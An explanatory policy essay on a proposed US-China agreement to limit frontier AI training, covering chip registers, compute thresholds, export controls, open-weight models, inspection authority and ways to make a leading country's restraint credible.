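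Countries would first locate their AI chips and gather them into facilities that inspectors can monitor, since nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Countries could then ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require oversight of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

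Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster below the 16-chip limit poses little threat on its own. Someone could still connect several such clusters or wait for better methods.

The proposal also restricts research because of that second possibility. It would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training large models on scattered consumer hardware. This ban is the most troubling part of the proposal. Data centres are easier to monitor because they use a lot of power and are hard to move, whereas research can be done on a whiteboard. Enforcing the ban would mean watching what scientists read, write and discuss, and much of the forbidden work would look like ordinary computer science.

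Countries would relax the restrictions last, once development could go ahead without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for any of this does not exist. In 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if countries carried it out then, but warned that progress in AI could make it less so. AI has since become much better at AI research, which presumably reduces the computing power a secret project would need.

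People who find the treaty extreme can still use parts of it. A government that only wanted an if-then agreement would need the same chip register and many of the same inspectors. It could set these up now and add limits on training only if a model crossed a threshold. Setting them up early would be valuable because a country that agreed on limits in an emergency without a register would have no way to enforce them.

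### Fear of falling behind, and the fight over chips

The most common objection to any limit is that the other side will cheat or catch up. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. He also said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. That is plausible for a promise to keep a human in the decision, which is only a small disadvantage in a slow operation, but it would be much less plausible for a promise to stop training.

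The reply is that a verified limit restrains both countries, so the one that is ahead keeps much of its lead. This reply is weaker if one country can do more within the limit. A country with more chips could run more copies of its existing models, and one with better spies could steal the other's model weights while the limit is in force. The reply also would not persuade a government that thinks it can win outright.

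The United States has acted on this fear by restricting China's access to advanced chips. It allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but nothing more advanced. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times*.

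In theory, this lets the United States offer chips in exchange for inspections that would cover the chips it sold. Nothing suggests that it has tried. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled chip controls out of the September talks. China complained about recent American trade restrictions in a video call on 6 November, but Xinhua's account, *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026), does not mention chips. Keeping chip controls separate probably made it easier to agree on a hotline. It would be much harder to keep them out of a negotiation over limits, because China would be unlikely to accept a cap on computing from a country that was also trying to reduce its chip supply.

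The leverage may not last either. Bessent noted that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. American controls cannot restrict the chips China makes for itself, and an American register would not list them. The controls have also made it harder to use chips for verification. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any. A monitor that reports to an international inspector would look much like the device the regulator was worried about. The two countries would probably have to design the monitor together, or each inspect the other's version.

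### Countries and models outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and other countries with ambitious AI companies. This is less of a problem for now because these countries depend on the same few chip suppliers. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-members, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. The restriction would become less effective as better methods reduced the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model.

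Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, went further in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He reasoned that if superintelligence would kill everyone, even a war would be less dangerous than letting one country build it. The argument depends entirely on that premise, which the country under attack would presumably not accept. Launching an airstrike on the basis of ambiguous test results would also be risky.

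Models that anyone can download are a separate problem, because no government can recall them. Suppose the best downloadable models are nine months behind the frontier, and the United States and China agree on strict filters for models that can help with a bioweapon. The filters would protect the public for about nine months, after which an attacker could download an equally capable model and strip out its safeguards. To protect the public for longer, the agreement would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models above the threshold.

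Such a rule would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. It would also hurt researchers and small companies everywhere, including independent safety researchers who need to look inside a capable model. One compromise would be to delay publication until defences were ready, for example until makers of synthetic DNA screened every order. Even without a rule, defenders with early access to the frontier model could use the nine months to prepare.

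### Who would hold the power

Many governments would see a limit on frontier AI as a way for the two leading countries to hold other countries back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest never to acquire any, and India has always refused to sign it. But the treaty also offered other members help with civilian nuclear energy. An AI agreement could similarly promise access to the strongest permitted models for medicine and science, and a say in when to lift the limits. India or Brazil might still prefer to have its own model, just as many countries prefer to have their own reactors.

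The opposite worry is that the inspectors would become too powerful. A body that could see every large computation and order it to stop would have great control over the world's economy. Baker and colleagues therefore insist on guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. The designers could let the body check and report but leave enforcement to governments, or build monitors that reveal only whether a rule has been broken. They could also require several countries to approve any order to shut down a data centre. Each of these precautions would make abuse harder but would also slow the response to an emergency.

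Opponents of a world authority should also consider the risk that, without one, a single company or government could reach superintelligence first and have more power than any inspectorate, with nobody to check it. This argument persuades people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think of AI as normal technology see an agency with access to the world's data centres as the larger and more certain danger.

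### Making a leader's promise believable

The leading country can promise to hold back and not to use its advantage against others, but it would be most tempted to break that promise once its advantage had become overwhelming. Its rivals know this in advance, so they have reason to keep racing even if the promise is sincere. Verification makes this worse in one way, because an inspection that shows a model has crossed a threshold also shows everyone who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found that teams in a modelled AI race took greater risks the more they knew about one another's capabilities.

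American promises have another weakness. A president can reverse a predecessor's agreement unless the Senate has approved it as a treaty, which takes a two-thirds vote. In 2018 Trump left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to it. Chinese negotiators can expect the next president, or the same one after a change of mind, to do the same with an agreement on AI.

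The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make its intentions believable. It can accept a loss now that an insincere state would not accept, or it can tie its hands so that breaking its word later would harm it. A leading country could accept such a loss by opening its own data centres to inspectors before asking others to do the same, or by spending heavily on defences it would share. It could tie its hands by putting its promise into law, or by placing some of its chips in a neutral country where they would work only with the consent of both sides. Either government could then switch off the machines the other needed, so each would have leverage that doesn't depend on goodwill.

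Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher version in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that tried to seize a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with physical attacks on data centres. The leader would hold back for fear of sabotage. The states would not have to trust each other, but each would have to see how close the other was to a decisive lead, and they would have to agree roughly on how close was too close. If a state misjudged either, it could start a conflict despite the deterrent.

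Kennedy used a gentler method on 10 June 1963. With talks on a nuclear test ban stuck, he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise took effect at once, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. The United States could make a similar offer on AI by declaring that its companies would not train models above a certain size as long as China's did not. Other countries could detect a breach of Kennedy's promise from far away, but detecting a breach of an AI promise would require a chip register and regular inspections, which the two countries have not begun to set up together.
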